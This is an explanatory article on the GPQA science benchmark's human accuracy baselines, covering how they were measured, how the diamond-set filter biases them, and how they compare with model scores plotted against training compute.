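# GPQA's human accuracy levels as points on a training-compute curve

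## What GPQA tests and what it means to place people on a compute curve

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, released in November 2023. Researchers use it to test large language models such as OpenAI's GPT-4. MLCommons' *GPQA Diamond* lists David Rein, Betty Li Hou and Asa Cooper Stickland among GPQA's authors.

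The GPQA team also tested people. Specialists from outside a question's field, with full access to the web, picked the right answer about 34% of the time, a figure that *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) repeats in its description of the test. Specialists inside the field reached 65%, or 74% after a correction for their own evident mistakes, according to *Can Good Benchmarks Contain Mistakes?*, an essay by a GPQA co-author. These human scores can be marked on a chart of models' accuracy against the computation used to train them. The distance between the marks then gives a rough estimate of how much more training models needed to get from the outsiders' score to the specialists'.

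### Questions that an outsider cannot easily check

Interest in such questions comes from research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor. A person without chemistry training who asks a model for the product of a long synthesis cannot look the answer up as they could the capital of Mongolia, so they have to trust it or find an indirect way to judge it. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes the goal as techniques for reliably using or training a model that is more capable than its operators in important ways but not reliably aligned, meaning they cannot count on it to do what they intend.

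Experiments on this problem need a gap in expertise and a way to tell who was right. In sandwiching, non-experts work with a more capable helper, and the experimenters compare their answers with what experts would have said. Multiple-choice questions make this comparison easier because a fixed answer key can stand in for the experts at test time. The gap in expertise is harder to obtain. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) created one artificially by letting two debaters read a long fictional story that the judge could not read. The judge had to answer a question about the story from the debate alone, without help from prior knowledge, because the story was invented.

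GPQA has a gap between experts and outsiders that researchers don't have to create artificially. Outsiders can see the whole question and search for anything, but they still usually fail because they lack years of study in the field. That makes GPQA a natural test bed for oversight research, and *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) includes it among the tasks on which weaker models judged stronger ones. Most people who quote GPQA scores today simply want to know how good a model is at hard science.

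### Format, chance level and the three sets

Each question has four options and one correct answer, so the chance level, or the expected accuracy from blind guessing, is 25%. The subjects divide into narrower fields, and Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, part of an open library of model tests, lets users run only the questions in genetics or quantum mechanics.

To adjust the human figures for that baseline, suppose a test-taker knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses on the rest. Accuracy is then *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so an accuracy of 34% corresponds to knowing 12% of the answers, and 65% to knowing 53%. The conversion is rough, because real people rule out one or two options and guess among the others, but it shows how close the outsiders were to guessing, even with a search engine.

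A model can also score below chance. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests models itself, gives no credit for answers in the wrong format. Yi-34B-Chat, a model from 2023, averaged 15% over 16 runs for this reason. Scores near the bottom of the scale therefore reflect a model's ability to follow instructions as much as its scientific ability.

The questions come in three sets, each a selection from the one before:

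- The extended set holds all the questions that the authors collected, before any filtering. Klu's *GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A)*, a software vendor's glossary page, puts it at 546 questions. The GPQA author's essay gives no count, so that number remains unconfirmed.
- The main set has 448 questions.
- The diamond set has the 198 questions that survived the strictest filtering. Epoch AI (2024) chose it as one of the first two tests for its public database of model results, calling it a higher-quality subset, and nearly all the model scores in circulation refer to it.

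Luck matters on a test of 198 questions, each worth about half a percentage point. A model that guessed on every question would score within about three points of 25% in roughly two attempts out of three. The outsiders' 34% is only nine points above chance, so a single run is poor evidence of whether a weak model's true accuracy is above or below that mark.

### Training compute and the logarithmic axis

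A language model consists largely of numbers, called parameters, which training repeatedly adjusts to improve the model's output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication.

Training compute varies widely between models. Epoch AI estimates 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama 2-70B, which Meta released in July 2023, and 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1-405B, released a year later. The largest training runs likely passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of that report.

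Analysts plot training compute on a logarithmic axis because, on a linear axis long enough for the largest of these runs, the smaller models would be crowded together at the left edge. Equal distances on a logarithmic axis represent equal factors, so the step from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP is as long as the step from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, although the second adds ten times as much computation. A factor of ten is one order of magnitude, and the base-10 logarithm of any ratio expresses it in orders of magnitude. Llama 3.1-405B took about 47 times the training compute of Llama 2-70B, and log₁₀ 47 is about 1.7, so the two models are about 1.7 orders of magnitude apart.

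A second reason for the logarithmic axis is that accuracy seems to rise with the logarithm of compute. Epoch AI found that most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP struggle to beat chance on the diamond set, and that beyond that point accuracy rises by around 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. If the pattern held exactly, the first 12 points above 10²⁴ FLOP would take an extra 9 × 10²⁴ operations, and the next 12 points would take ten times that.

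### What the axis counts

Training happens in stages, and the compute figures do not treat them all alike.

In pre-training, the initial stage of training, the model learns to predict what comes next in a large body of text. This stage accounts for most of the compute in the usual estimates. Epoch AI checks its figure for Llama 3.1-405B by multiplying six operations by 405 billion parameters and by 15.6 trillion tokens, the word fragments that make up the training text.

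Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining, including fine-tuning on a smaller set of selected examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's better attempts. Epoch AI tests only the chat or instruct versions of models, which have been post-trained, so every point on its GPQA chart reflects some post-training as well as the compute on the axis.

A reasoning model is a model trained with reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI announced one such model, o1, in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) and reported that its performance improved with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking about each problem.

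That second ingredient is test-time compute, the computation a model uses to answer a question, as opposed to the computation used to train it. In OpenAI's results, GPT-4o, an earlier model, scored 50.6% on the diamond set when it answered each question once, and 56.1% when OpenAI sampled 64 answers to each question and took the most common one. Its training compute was the same in both cases, so on a chart with training compute along the bottom, the extra 5.5 points would move GPT-4o straight up. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) is about ways of using test-time compute, and the diamond set is one of its two test beds.

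### Drawing the human lines

The procedure itself is simple. Draw one horizontal line across the chart at the non-expert level, 34%, and another at the expert level, 65%. Place each model at its training compute and its score. Then find where the models pass each line. The crossing point is the training compute at which a model, or a curve fitted to many models, reaches a given human level. With one crossing point for each line, the distance between them is

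log₁₀ (compute at the expert crossing ÷ compute at the non-expert crossing).

As an example with invented figures, if models passed the lower line at 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the upper line at 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the upper line would take 100 times as much compute, a gap of two orders of magnitude.

Models rarely match a human accuracy level exactly. In Epoch AI's tests, Llama 2-70B scored 25%, which is chance, and Llama 3.1-405B scored 51%. Going by these two alone, the non-expert crossing lies somewhere between 8.1 × 10²³ and 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That range spans 1.7 orders of magnitude, which is too wide to be much use, and the two scores show only that the expert crossing lies above it. Adding models narrows the range. Fitting a curve gives a single number but assumes that the models belong on one curve. A model also needs both an accuracy score and a compute estimate to be included, so Epoch AI leaves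 o1 out of its compute trend because it has no estimate of o1's training compute.

The people behind the lower line were capable scientists with time and a search engine. The people behind the upper line differed from them mostly in having specialist knowledge and the judgement that comes with it. The gap between the lines is meant to measure that difference in training compute, as how many times more computation it took to train a model that performs like a specialist on these questions than one that performs like a capable outsider.

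A model on the expert line matches the experts' accuracy on these questions, but it doesn't necessarily know what an expert knows, since two test-takers can both score 65% and miss quite different questions. When o1 outscored the PhD holders OpenAI had recruited to answer the diamond questions, the company wrote that o1 was better at some problems a PhD would be expected to solve, not that it was more capable than a PhD in all respects. The gap also doesn't estimate how much computation a scientist's brain does, or how many FLOP a doctorate would take, because the human results set only the heights of the lines and all the compute values come from the models.

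The best models now score far above both lines. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) reports that GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA appeared in 2023 and that GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, an independent leaderboard, lists GPT-5.2 at 91.67%. Its highest score as of 1 September 2026 was 95.45%, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because scores have bunched near the top. The crossing points can therefore be found among existing models, without extrapolating to future ones.

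### Two exams on one chart

The chart's expert and non-expert levels come from people answering GPQA's extended set, while the model scores nearly always come from the diamond set. A 65% line across a chart of diamond scores therefore compares people and models on different sets of questions, and the diamond questions were selected from the extended set partly based on how people had answered them.

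Published accuracy figures seldom make clear which set of GPQA questions they cover. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, says that PhD experts achieve 65% and skilled non-experts 34% on the 198 questions of the diamond set, but those results come from the extended set. Inspect Evals gives 65% for experts in its introduction and 69.7% in the notes to its results, without explaining the difference. OpenAI, in its comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-5.2, cites an expert baseline of 70% and refers only to "GPQA". The 92% for GPT-5.2 almost certainly belongs to the diamond set, because it closely matches the Vals AI result, but a reader who took the baseline from one of these pages and the model score from another could easily draw the human accuracy line at the wrong height. On a curve that rises about 12 points per order of magnitude of training compute, a five-point error in the line's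 height moves its crossing point by roughly 0.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 2.6 in compute.

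## How the non-expert and expert accuracies were measured

GPQA's human scores come from checks that its authors ran on their own questions. If a second expert independently picks the option the question's writer marked as correct, the question probably has a right answer. If capable people from other fields get it wrong even with full web access, the answer is probably hard to look up. The authors averaged each group's accuracy to get the 65% expert level and the 34% non-expert level.

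The most detailed first-hand account is *Can Good Benchmarks Contain Mistakes?*, a GPQA co-author's essay on the New York University (NYU) website. It has no byline, but David Rein, GPQA's first author, almost certainly wrote it. NYU's site files it under the user name idr2823, and Rein's account on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, is Idavidrein. The essay also ends by thanking Sam Bowman and Julian Michael, whom the bibliography dblp lists as Rein's co-authors on GPQA.

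Rein said in an interview, published by The Transcript Desk as *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, that scalable oversight was a major motivation for GPQA. He wanted to test non-experts because a physicist answering a chemistry question with a search engine is in a similar position to a person supervising a model that knows more than they do.

### Two experts and three outsiders

A specialist wrote each question in their own field and marked the correct option. Another specialist in that field then tried to answer it and left comments. The writer could revise the question once in response before another specialist in the field tried it. Three specialists from other fields also tried it.

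One example is a quantum computing question about Kraus operators, a set of matrices that describe how a noisy process changes a quantum state. The first expert admitted to a careless mistake, pointed out that a solver could find the answer by checking which options met two mathematical conditions, and said they liked the question a lot. The second expert objected that the question assigned Kraus operators to the state, when they belong to the process. The writer had already used the single revision, so the wording stayed in. One of the formulas also had a wrong coefficient. Even so, a physicist who contacted the essay's author after GPQA's release said that the marked answer was recognisably the correct one.

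The first expert admitted making a mistake, so the experts must have seen the writer's answer after giving their own. The 74% figure depends on the experts having seen that answer.

*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* reports that the experts held PhDs in the relevant field or were working towards one. They answered each other's questions, so the person who wrote one question could be the expert checking another. The non-experts were specialists in other fields, so a physicist counted as a non-expert on a chemistry question. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, says in its podcast episode *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that when the experts tried each other's questions, the physicists found the chemistry ones really hard.

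The non-experts had unrestricted web access, but it is unconfirmed whether the experts did too. If they did, the 31-point gap in accuracy comes mostly from the experts' training in the field. If the experts worked from memory, the gap understates the lead they would have with web access.

### Time, pay and cost

A low score is weak evidence that a question is difficult if the people answering it didn't try. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* gave participants no direct reward for correct answers, and the experimenters judged from the participants' long comments and questions that they had made a serious effort. GPQA paid large bonuses for correct answers, though the size of the bonuses is unconfirmed. The non-experts spent over 35 minutes on each question on average, which the NYU essay attributes to the bonuses and to their own interest.

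GPQA cost about $120,000 to produce, without the author's own salary, and the people who worked on it earned almost $100 an hour on average. The author gives a rough breakdown of the time behind each question:

| Step | People | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the question | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| Expert validation | 2 | 15 | 30 |
| Non-expert validation | 3 | 20 | 60 |
| All steps | 6 | | 120 |

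Two hours at $100 an hour comes to $200 a question, so $120,000 would pay for 600 questions. This is close enough to Klu's figure of 546 questions for the extended set to make that figure plausible, but it doesn't confirm it. The breakdown is approximate, as its author says. It allows each outsider 20 minutes, but the outsiders actually took over 35.

If the figure of 15 minutes per expert is about right, the outsiders spent more than twice as long on each question as the experts and still scored far lower, so lack of time doesn't explain their low accuracy. Lack of time may partly explain why the experts didn't score higher. The author notes that they could have spent much longer on each question, at a total cost that could reach high six or even seven figures.

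Recruitment was another limit, because most people with the deepest expertise already have good jobs and aren't looking for extra income. A project like GPQA therefore depends partly on their wish to contribute. The expert level is best read as the accuracy of a specialist with doctoral training who spends perhaps 15 minutes on a colleague's question. A leading authority with an afternoon to work on it might do considerably better.

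### From 65% to 74%

On the extended set, the experts chose the question writer's answer 65% of the time. A different answer can mean that the question is faulty or that the expert made a mistake. Some of these disagreements must be expert mistakes, because the questions are very hard and two people in the same subfield can know quite different things.

To find out how many, GPQA's authors read through all the experts' responses by hand. In 25% of the disagreements, the expert had explicitly said or described how they went wrong. The authors counted those cases as agreement with the writer:

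- Disagreements: 100 − 65 = 35 points.
- Disagreements with an admitted mistake: 0.25 × 35 = 8.75 points.
- Expert agreement rate: 65 + 8.75 = 73.75, or about 74%.

The other 26% of the experts' answers differed from the writer's without any admitted mistake.

Experts scored 65% on GPQA. The 74% figure discounts wrong answers that experts later recognised as mistakes. Models get no such allowance, because their wrong answers count as wrong even if they could identify the error after seeing the key. A 65% expert line therefore scores both in the same way, whereas a 74% line holds models to a stricter standard than the experts met.

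In the essay's account, the 74% corrects for mistakes the experts found in their own answers, and every question stays in the total. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* appears to misread this correction, describing the 74% as the experts' accuracy after discounting questions that they had identified as flawed in retrospect. Getting from 65% to 74% by removing questions would mean dropping about 12% of them, all ones the experts had answered wrongly.

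### The agreement rate as a ceiling

The author uses the 74% to estimate how many questions in the extended set are sound. If experts agree on the answers to 74% of the questions, up to 26% may contain mistakes. A model that gets better at science should gain points on the sound questions first. Above 74%, gains increasingly come from questions where the marked answer may be wrong, and a model gets those points by predicting the mistakes that question writers tend to make. The author therefore treats 74% as an estimated accuracy ceiling for the extended set, above which differences between models may not be worth much attention.

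Other tests written by experts have had the same problem. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) is an audit that includes 202 text-only physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a large collection of very hard academic questions. The auditors examined 98 rejected questions and traced 86 to errors in the benchmark, four to errors in the grading and only eight to errors by the model. Without the 86 faulty questions, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47% to 79%. If the auditors looked only at questions the model had failed, as the breakdown suggests, their corrections could hardly have lowered its score, so 79% may be slightly too high. Still, 43% of the 202 questions were faulty, so a model could score at most about 57% by answering correctly.

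GPQA's 74% ceiling is an estimate that could be too low or too high. Some experts probably made mistakes that they never noticed or admitted, in which case more than 74% of the questions are sound. Others may have picked the marked answer to a faulty question by luck or for a wrong reason, which would make the estimate too high.

Two experts tried each question. If the 65% is an average over both attempts, which is unconfirmed, at least one expert could have disagreed with the marked answer on anywhere from 35% to 70% of the questions. A question on which both experts reject the marked answer is much more suspect than one on which they split, but the average doesn't show how many questions there are of each kind. The first expert also saw the question before it was revised, so some of the disagreements may concern faults that the writer then fixed.

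A model can still score above the ceiling. If it answered every sound question correctly and its guesses matched the key on a quarter of the faulty ones, it would reach 74 + 26/4, or about 80%. It could score higher still by working out what the question's writer had in mind, as the first expert and the physicist did with the flawed question about Kraus operators. The author sees some value in this, since understanding other people's mistakes is a useful skill in many fields.

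The 74% ceiling does not apply to the diamond set, because filtering removed many of the doubtful questions. The author puts the share of sound diamond questions somewhere between 74% and 100% and guesses that few are faulty, but admits that this is an intuition unsupported by measurements. A later check supports the guess. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) used diamond questions to build 396 worked solutions, some correct and some with deliberate errors, for testing whether models can spot flawed reasoning. Expert annotators marked 382 of the 396 (96%) as reliable, meaning that the question and its options were unambiguous and ready to use. The annotators were preparing a dataset and weren't answering the questions blind, so their judgments are weaker evidence than if they had reached the same answers independently, but they still make a ceiling near 74% very unlikely.

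### Correcting for guessing

Taking out the credit for blind guessing, with the formula (accuracy − 25) ÷ 75, lowers all three human figures:

| Level | Raw figure | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Non-expert level | 34% | 12% |
| Expert level | 65% | 53% |
| Expert agreement rate | 74% | 65% |

The 65% in the last row matches the experts' raw accuracy by coincidence. That row is also the least exact of the three, because the formula assumes that every point came from an answer someone gave, but almost nine of the 74 points came from comments.

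The experts' accuracy was a little less than twice the non-experts' before the correction and more than four times as high after it, at 53% against 12%.

Even 12% may overstate how many answers the non-experts knew, because a trained scientist can often see that one option has the wrong units or an absurd size. Someone who knew none of the answers but ruled out one wrong option on every question and guessed among the other three would score 33%, almost exactly what the non-experts scored.

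The non-experts' advantage over chance is small but probably real. If three non-experts tried each of 546 questions, there were about 1,640 attempts. Treating the attempts as independent gives a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, so a nine-point lead over chance would be very unlikely to occur by luck. The true margin of error is wider, because the same person answered many questions and three people answered each one. In The Transcript Desk's interview, Rein said that error bars of this type are good practice but almost always cover only a tiny fraction of the real uncertainty.

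Those nine points include both what the outsiders found online and what they already knew from their scientific training. Separating the two would require a comparison group of outsiders working without the web. If that group scored 25% or higher, the web helped by at most nine points. But the group might score below 25% if the wrong options were tempting enough, which would mean the web helped by more. Either way, capable scientists still had no reliable answer to most questions after more than half an hour of searching, so the name "Google-proof" seems fair for people using a search engine in this way.

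### Who the "non-experts" were

The term "non-expert" is misleading because these people had years of scientific training. They could read a technical paper, judge the quality of a source and recognise an implausible number. They also had a financial incentive to answer correctly. Their 34% accuracy therefore doesn't measure how the general public would score.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners with difficult biology problems. The ten participants who worked on the written and multiple-choice questions came from fields such as English, philosophy and political science, so they were closer to the general public than GPQA's non-experts. When they worked without models, they could search the web but had to turn off AI-written summaries. The experts used for comparison had 15 to 30 minutes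 for each question and could consult anything except language models and colleagues.

GPQA's non-experts were much better prepared than that group. It is unconfirmed whether GPQA also barred them from using chatbots, but a chatbot would have been of limited help, since GPT-4 scored only 39%.

On a four-option test, even a large difference in preparation can produce only a small difference in score. People with no scientific background would presumably score near 25%, perhaps slightly higher, or lower if the wrong options misled them. A line for the general public would then be only about nine points below the non-expert line. It would also be nearly useless on the chart, because a model can reach 25% by guessing at random.

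The 34% is also an average, so some non-experts may have scored far higher. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, the experimenters excluded one participant from each group of five for scoring much higher than the others without a model's help. They suspected that these participants were unusually good at trivia and speed-reading, and including them would probably have undermined the assumption that participants lacked the relevant knowledge. A similar outlier in GPQA might be a chemist who had once studied physics. The spread of individual non-experts' scores is unconfirmed.

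These gaps make it harder to compare models with people. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, says that developers who cite a human baseline should report the number of participants, the resources they could use, the experts' fields, and any differences between the human test and the model's test. For GPQA, the experts' fields and the non-experts' web access are clear, but the number of participants and the experts' tools are not.

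The human and model tests differ in access to search. Epoch AI gives a model the question and an instruction to reason step by step, with no worked examples and an empty system prompt, which is where developers usually put standing instructions. Vals AI also used a version with five worked examples. Neither organisation mentions a search tool in its description of the test, so models usually answer from what they learned in training, while the non-experts who scored 34% could look up anything they liked.

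Lacking web search may disadvantage the model less than it appears to, because the model has already trained on a great deal of web text, which may include much of what the non-experts would have searched for. A model that scores 34% without search matches the accuracy of non-experts who had it, but that score doesn't show that the model could find and judge unfamiliar sources as they did.

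## Choosing the human figure that matches the question set

Recomputing the same test-takers' accuracy on the diamond questions alone does not fix the mismatch between extended-set human scores and diamond-set model scores. The resulting figures are misleading because those people's own answers decided which questions entered the diamond set.

### How a question entered the diamond set

GPQA's authors kept a question for the diamond set only if the answers of its two expert validators and three non-experts met two conditions:

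- Both experts picked the marked answer, or one did and the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake.
- No more than one of the three non-experts picked the marked answer, according to Vals AI.

If both chemists solve a chemistry question but two of the three outsiders do too, the authors drop it as too easy for outsiders. If one chemist solves a question and the other prefers a different option without showing any error, the authors drop it as possibly faulty. But if the second chemist sees from the solution that they made a slip in their own calculation, the authors keep the question.

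Short descriptions of GPQA often leave out the allowance for a demonstrable mistake. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, for instance, describes the diamond questions as those that both experts answered correctly. If that were true, the experts' accuracy on the set would be 100%, but the published figure is about 81%.

Artificial Analysis calls the diamond questions the most challenging in GPQA, which is fair for people outside the field. But the diamond set excludes any question that both experts got wrong, which removed some of the hardest questions for specialists along with the faulty ones.

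### What the filter does to the outsiders' score

The filter lowers the outsiders' score. Suppose, for example, that all the questions are equally hard for outsiders, and each of the three has a 34% chance of getting any question right, independently of the others.

| Outsiders who get it right | Share of questions | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66³ = 28.7% | Yes |
| One | 3 × 0.34 × 0.66² = 44.4% | Yes |
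| Two | 3 × 0.34² × 0.66 = 22.9% | No |
| Three | 0.34³ = 3.9% | No |

The filter keeps about 73% of the questions. On most of those, one outsider in three was right, and on the rest nobody was. The outsiders' accuracy on the kept questions is therefore

(44.4 ÷ 3) ÷ 73.2 = 20%.

The outsiders' score has fallen by 14 points, though their ability hasn't changed and the kept questions are no harder than the others. It fell because the filter discarded the questions on which they had done well, including those where they had guessed correctly. Three new outsiders of the same ability would score 34% on the kept questions.

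This is a selection effect, a distortion caused by how the data were chosen. At most one outsider in three was right on any diamond question, so the original outsiders cannot have scored above 33.3% on the set, however capable they were. Even people who guessed every answer, with a 25% chance of success on each question, would appear to do worse than chance, because their accuracy on the questions that survived the same filter would be 16.7%.

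Outsiders reportedly score about 22% on the diamond set, but this figure is unconfirmed. If it is right, it is close to what the filter alone produces in the example, so it is weak evidence of how well outsiders can answer these questions. It doesn't show that trained scientists with a search engine do worse than random guessing.

Real questions differ in difficulty, and the filter keeps more of the ones that outsiders find hard. If outsiders could only guess on 80% of the questions but had a 70% chance on the other 20%, their overall accuracy would still be 34%. The filter would then keep 84% of the hard questions and 22% of the easy ones, and a new group of outsiders would score about 28% on what remains. This split is deliberately extreme, and a milder one would leave the new group's score nearer 34%.

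### What the filter does to the experts' score

The same filter raises the experts' score. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives the experts' accuracy on the diamond set as 81.3% in its text and 81.2% on its chart. The *AI Index Report 2026* gives 81.2% in both places. Both reports therefore confirm the figure of about 81%.

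Two experts answering 198 questions give 396 answers. If the published figure is the average over all of them, it should correspond to a whole number of correct answers, and 322 out of 396 is 81.3%. No whole number gives 81.2%. Under the filter's rules, every diamond question has either one or two correct expert answers. On the same assumption, 322 correct answers therefore means that both experts were right on 124 questions and only one was right on the other 74.

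The experts' 81% depends heavily on how many questions GPQA admitted under each part of the expert condition. If GPQA had required both experts to be right, the experts would have scored 100%. They could not have scored below 50%, however weak they were, because at least one of its two experts answered each question in the set correctly.

It is possible to estimate how far the 81% overstates what new experts would score. Let *q* be the chance that a new expert of the same ability answers a diamond question correctly. The most lenient filter that fits the rules would keep every question that at least one of the two experts got right. The original experts' accuracy on the kept questions would then be

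*q* ÷ [1 − (1 − *q*)²] = 1 ÷ (2 − *q*).

Setting this equal to 81.3% gives a *q* of about 77%. The actual filter was stricter, since it also dropped questions on which the experts disagreed and neither showed a clear mistake. A stricter filter inflates the score more, so 77% is an upper limit for new experts. The calculation assumes that the two experts' answers were independent and that the questions were equally hard. Letting the difficulty vary would lower the limit further.

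Models' scores get no such boost. The diamond set excludes questions on which both of GPQA's experts made careless mistakes, but a model loses the point for every careless mistake it makes on the set. Comparing a model's score with the experts' 81% therefore favors the experts.

### OpenAI's test of PhD holders

A fair human score for the diamond set has to come from people whose answers weren't used to choose the questions. OpenAI's test of PhD holders, which it ran for its September 2024 announcement of o1, meets that condition.

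Their accuracy, the recruited-expert level, was 69.7%. Sources that repeat this figure often obscure where it came from. Inspect Evals credits it to the GPQA paper, which is almost certainly a mistake, since the original experts' figure for the diamond set is 81%. An article in *Nature*, excerpted by the website Human Progress, is clearer about the source, reporting that OpenAI said its scholars had scored just under 70% on the diamond set. OpenAI later rounded the figure to 70% and set it beside GPT-4's score from November 2023, ten months before OpenAI announced the human test, so a reader could easily assume that the baseline was published with the benchmark.

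OpenAI's announcement gives very little detail about the test. It does not disclose:

- how many people took part, or how many answered each question;
- how long they had;
- whether they could use the web or other tools;
- whether they answered only questions in their own fields.

138 correct answers out of 198 would give 69.7%, so perhaps only one participant answered each question. This is weak evidence. About one in five percentages with one decimal place match some whole number of correct answers out of 198, so the match could easily be a coincidence.

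If there were 198 independent answers, the standard error was about 3.3 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 63% to 76%. That interval contains both the 65% expert level and the 74% expert agreement rate, so these figures alone are not enough to conclude that OpenAI's participants were better than GPQA's original experts.

The rules on tools matter more in OpenAI's test than they did in 2023. By September 2024 GPQA was public and chatbots were widely available, so a participant with unrestricted web access might have found the answers or asked a model for them, which would make the human score too high. A short time limit or low pay would make the score too low and o1 look better. There is no evidence that OpenAI did either, but it was comparing people with its own product, and readers cannot check the test conditions.

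The fields of OpenAI's participants are also unknown, but most participants probably answered questions in or near their specialities. GPQA's non-experts scored only 34% on the extended set, so a group working mostly outside its own fields would be unlikely to approach the participants' 70%.

If physicists answered the physics questions, chemists the chemistry and biologists the biology, the 69.7% is a panel's score. GPQA's 65% is also a panel score, because its experts worked only in their own domains. A single scientist who scored 65% in one subject and 34% in the other two would average about 44% on an exam split evenly between the three. A model must answer every question alone, so matching the panel is harder than matching any one of its members.

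An overall score can also hide large differences between subjects. OpenAI's table lists o1 at 92.8% in physics and 64.7% in chemistry but gives no human scores by subject. The chemists who took the test quite possibly did better than o1 in chemistry.

### How the two human tests measure up to reporting standards

Such thin documentation is common. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines, the human scores against which researchers compare models, using a checklist they had drawn up. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to measure differences between people and models reliably. They argue that this undermines many claims that models have reached "super-human" performance.

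*STREAM (ChemBio)* cites Wei and colleagues throughout its requirements for human baselines, each of which has a minimum level and a full-credit level. To meet the minimum, the developer must report the number of participants and their qualifications, score, time and resources. For full credit, it must also report how it recruited and motivated them, how long they actually spent, how uncertain the score is and how the human test differed from the model's.

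| What a report should state | GPQA's original validation | OpenAI's PhD test |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | Unconfirmed | Not disclosed |
| Qualifications | Experts held or were working towards PhDs in the question's field | PhDs; fields not disclosed |
| Recruitment | Unconfirmed | Not disclosed |
| Score | 65% for experts, 34% for non-experts (extended set) | 69.7% (diamond set) |
| Uncertainty | Unconfirmed | Not disclosed |
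| Time | About 15 minutes for experts, over 35 for non-experts | Not disclosed |
| Tools | Web for non-experts; unconfirmed for experts | Not disclosed |
| Incentives | Almost $100 an hour on average, with large bonuses for correct answers | Not disclosed |

GPQA may still report the details marked "unconfirmed" in the table. OpenAI's announcement fully meets only one of the minimum requirements, which is to give the score.

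The number of participants matters because small groups give noisy scores. *STREAM (ChemBio)* includes an invented example of good reporting in which 15 experts average 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 52% to 72%. That interval is wider than the gap between the 65% and 81% expert lines.

STREAM also relays Wei and colleagues' recommendation that researchers choose the sample size with a power calculation, which estimates in advance how much data they need to detect a difference of a given size. A researcher would need about 800 independent answers to have an 80% chance of telling a true accuracy of 69.7% from one of 65% at the usual 5% significance level. That is four complete passes through the diamond set, each by different specialists.

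Both expert figures for the diamond set have a serious weakness. GPQA's 81% is comparatively well documented, but selection biases it upwards. OpenAI's 69.7% comes from a poorly documented test, though as far as anyone can tell it is free of that bias. The missing documentation is the lesser problem when placing a line on a chart, because it leaves the figure uncertain in both directions, whereas the 81% is known to be too high, probably by at least four points.

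### Three different expert lines

Publishers use three different expert baselines for diamond scores. *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025), a study of how prompt wording affects models' answers, is among the sources that use 65%. It also applies the 74% and 34% figures to the diamond set.

Vals AI's results show how much this matters. It tested many models in a consistent way, and its leaderboard has 138 entries, some of them the same model with different settings.

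| Expert line | Who uses it for diamond scores | Vals AI entries above it |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | Artificial Analysis, *Prompting Science Report 1* | 105 |
| 69.7%, or about 70% | OpenAI | 96 |
| 81.2% | Stanford HAI | 65 |

Forty entries therefore score above or below the experts depending on which publisher's expert figure is used. In Vals AI's results, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 65.4%, which passes only the 65% line. OpenAI's o1 scored 73.2%, which also passes the 69.7% line. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.8%, less than half a point below the highest line, and OpenAI's o3 passed all three lines with 84.1%.

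The choice of human figure also changes the date when models first overtook experts. OpenAI names o1, in September 2024, as the first model to do so. Stanford HAI names o3, which OpenAI announced three months later with a score of 87.7%. Both claims are correct for the human figures they use.

Whether a model reaches the 65% human accuracy level can depend on who ran the evaluation. Anthropic claimed 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes the difference to evaluation settings, but the exact cause is hard to find because developers often don't report their settings.

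A higher human baseline also makes the models' lead look smaller. A Stanford HAI chart shows each year's best score as a percentage of the human baseline. Its best diamond score for 2025 is 93%, which is about 115% of an 81.2% baseline but 133% of a 69.7% baseline.

The differences between the human figures are even larger when converted to training compute. At Epoch AI's rate of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, raising the human figure from 65% to 81.2% raises the compute needed to match it by about 1.35 orders of magnitude, a factor of more than 20. The trend may not hold at accuracies that high, but an error close to this size would far exceed most other uncertainties in the comparison.

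### Which figures to use

For models tested on the diamond set, the best available expert figure is 69.7%. It comes from PhD holders who answered the diamond questions but whose answers weren't used to select them. It is also below the 77% limit for new experts derived above, so it is consistent with GPQA's own data. Because so little is known about the test, a chart should show the figure as a line with a band around it, from perhaps 63% to 76%. A model inside that band is roughly level with the experts, even if it scores a point or two above 69.7%.

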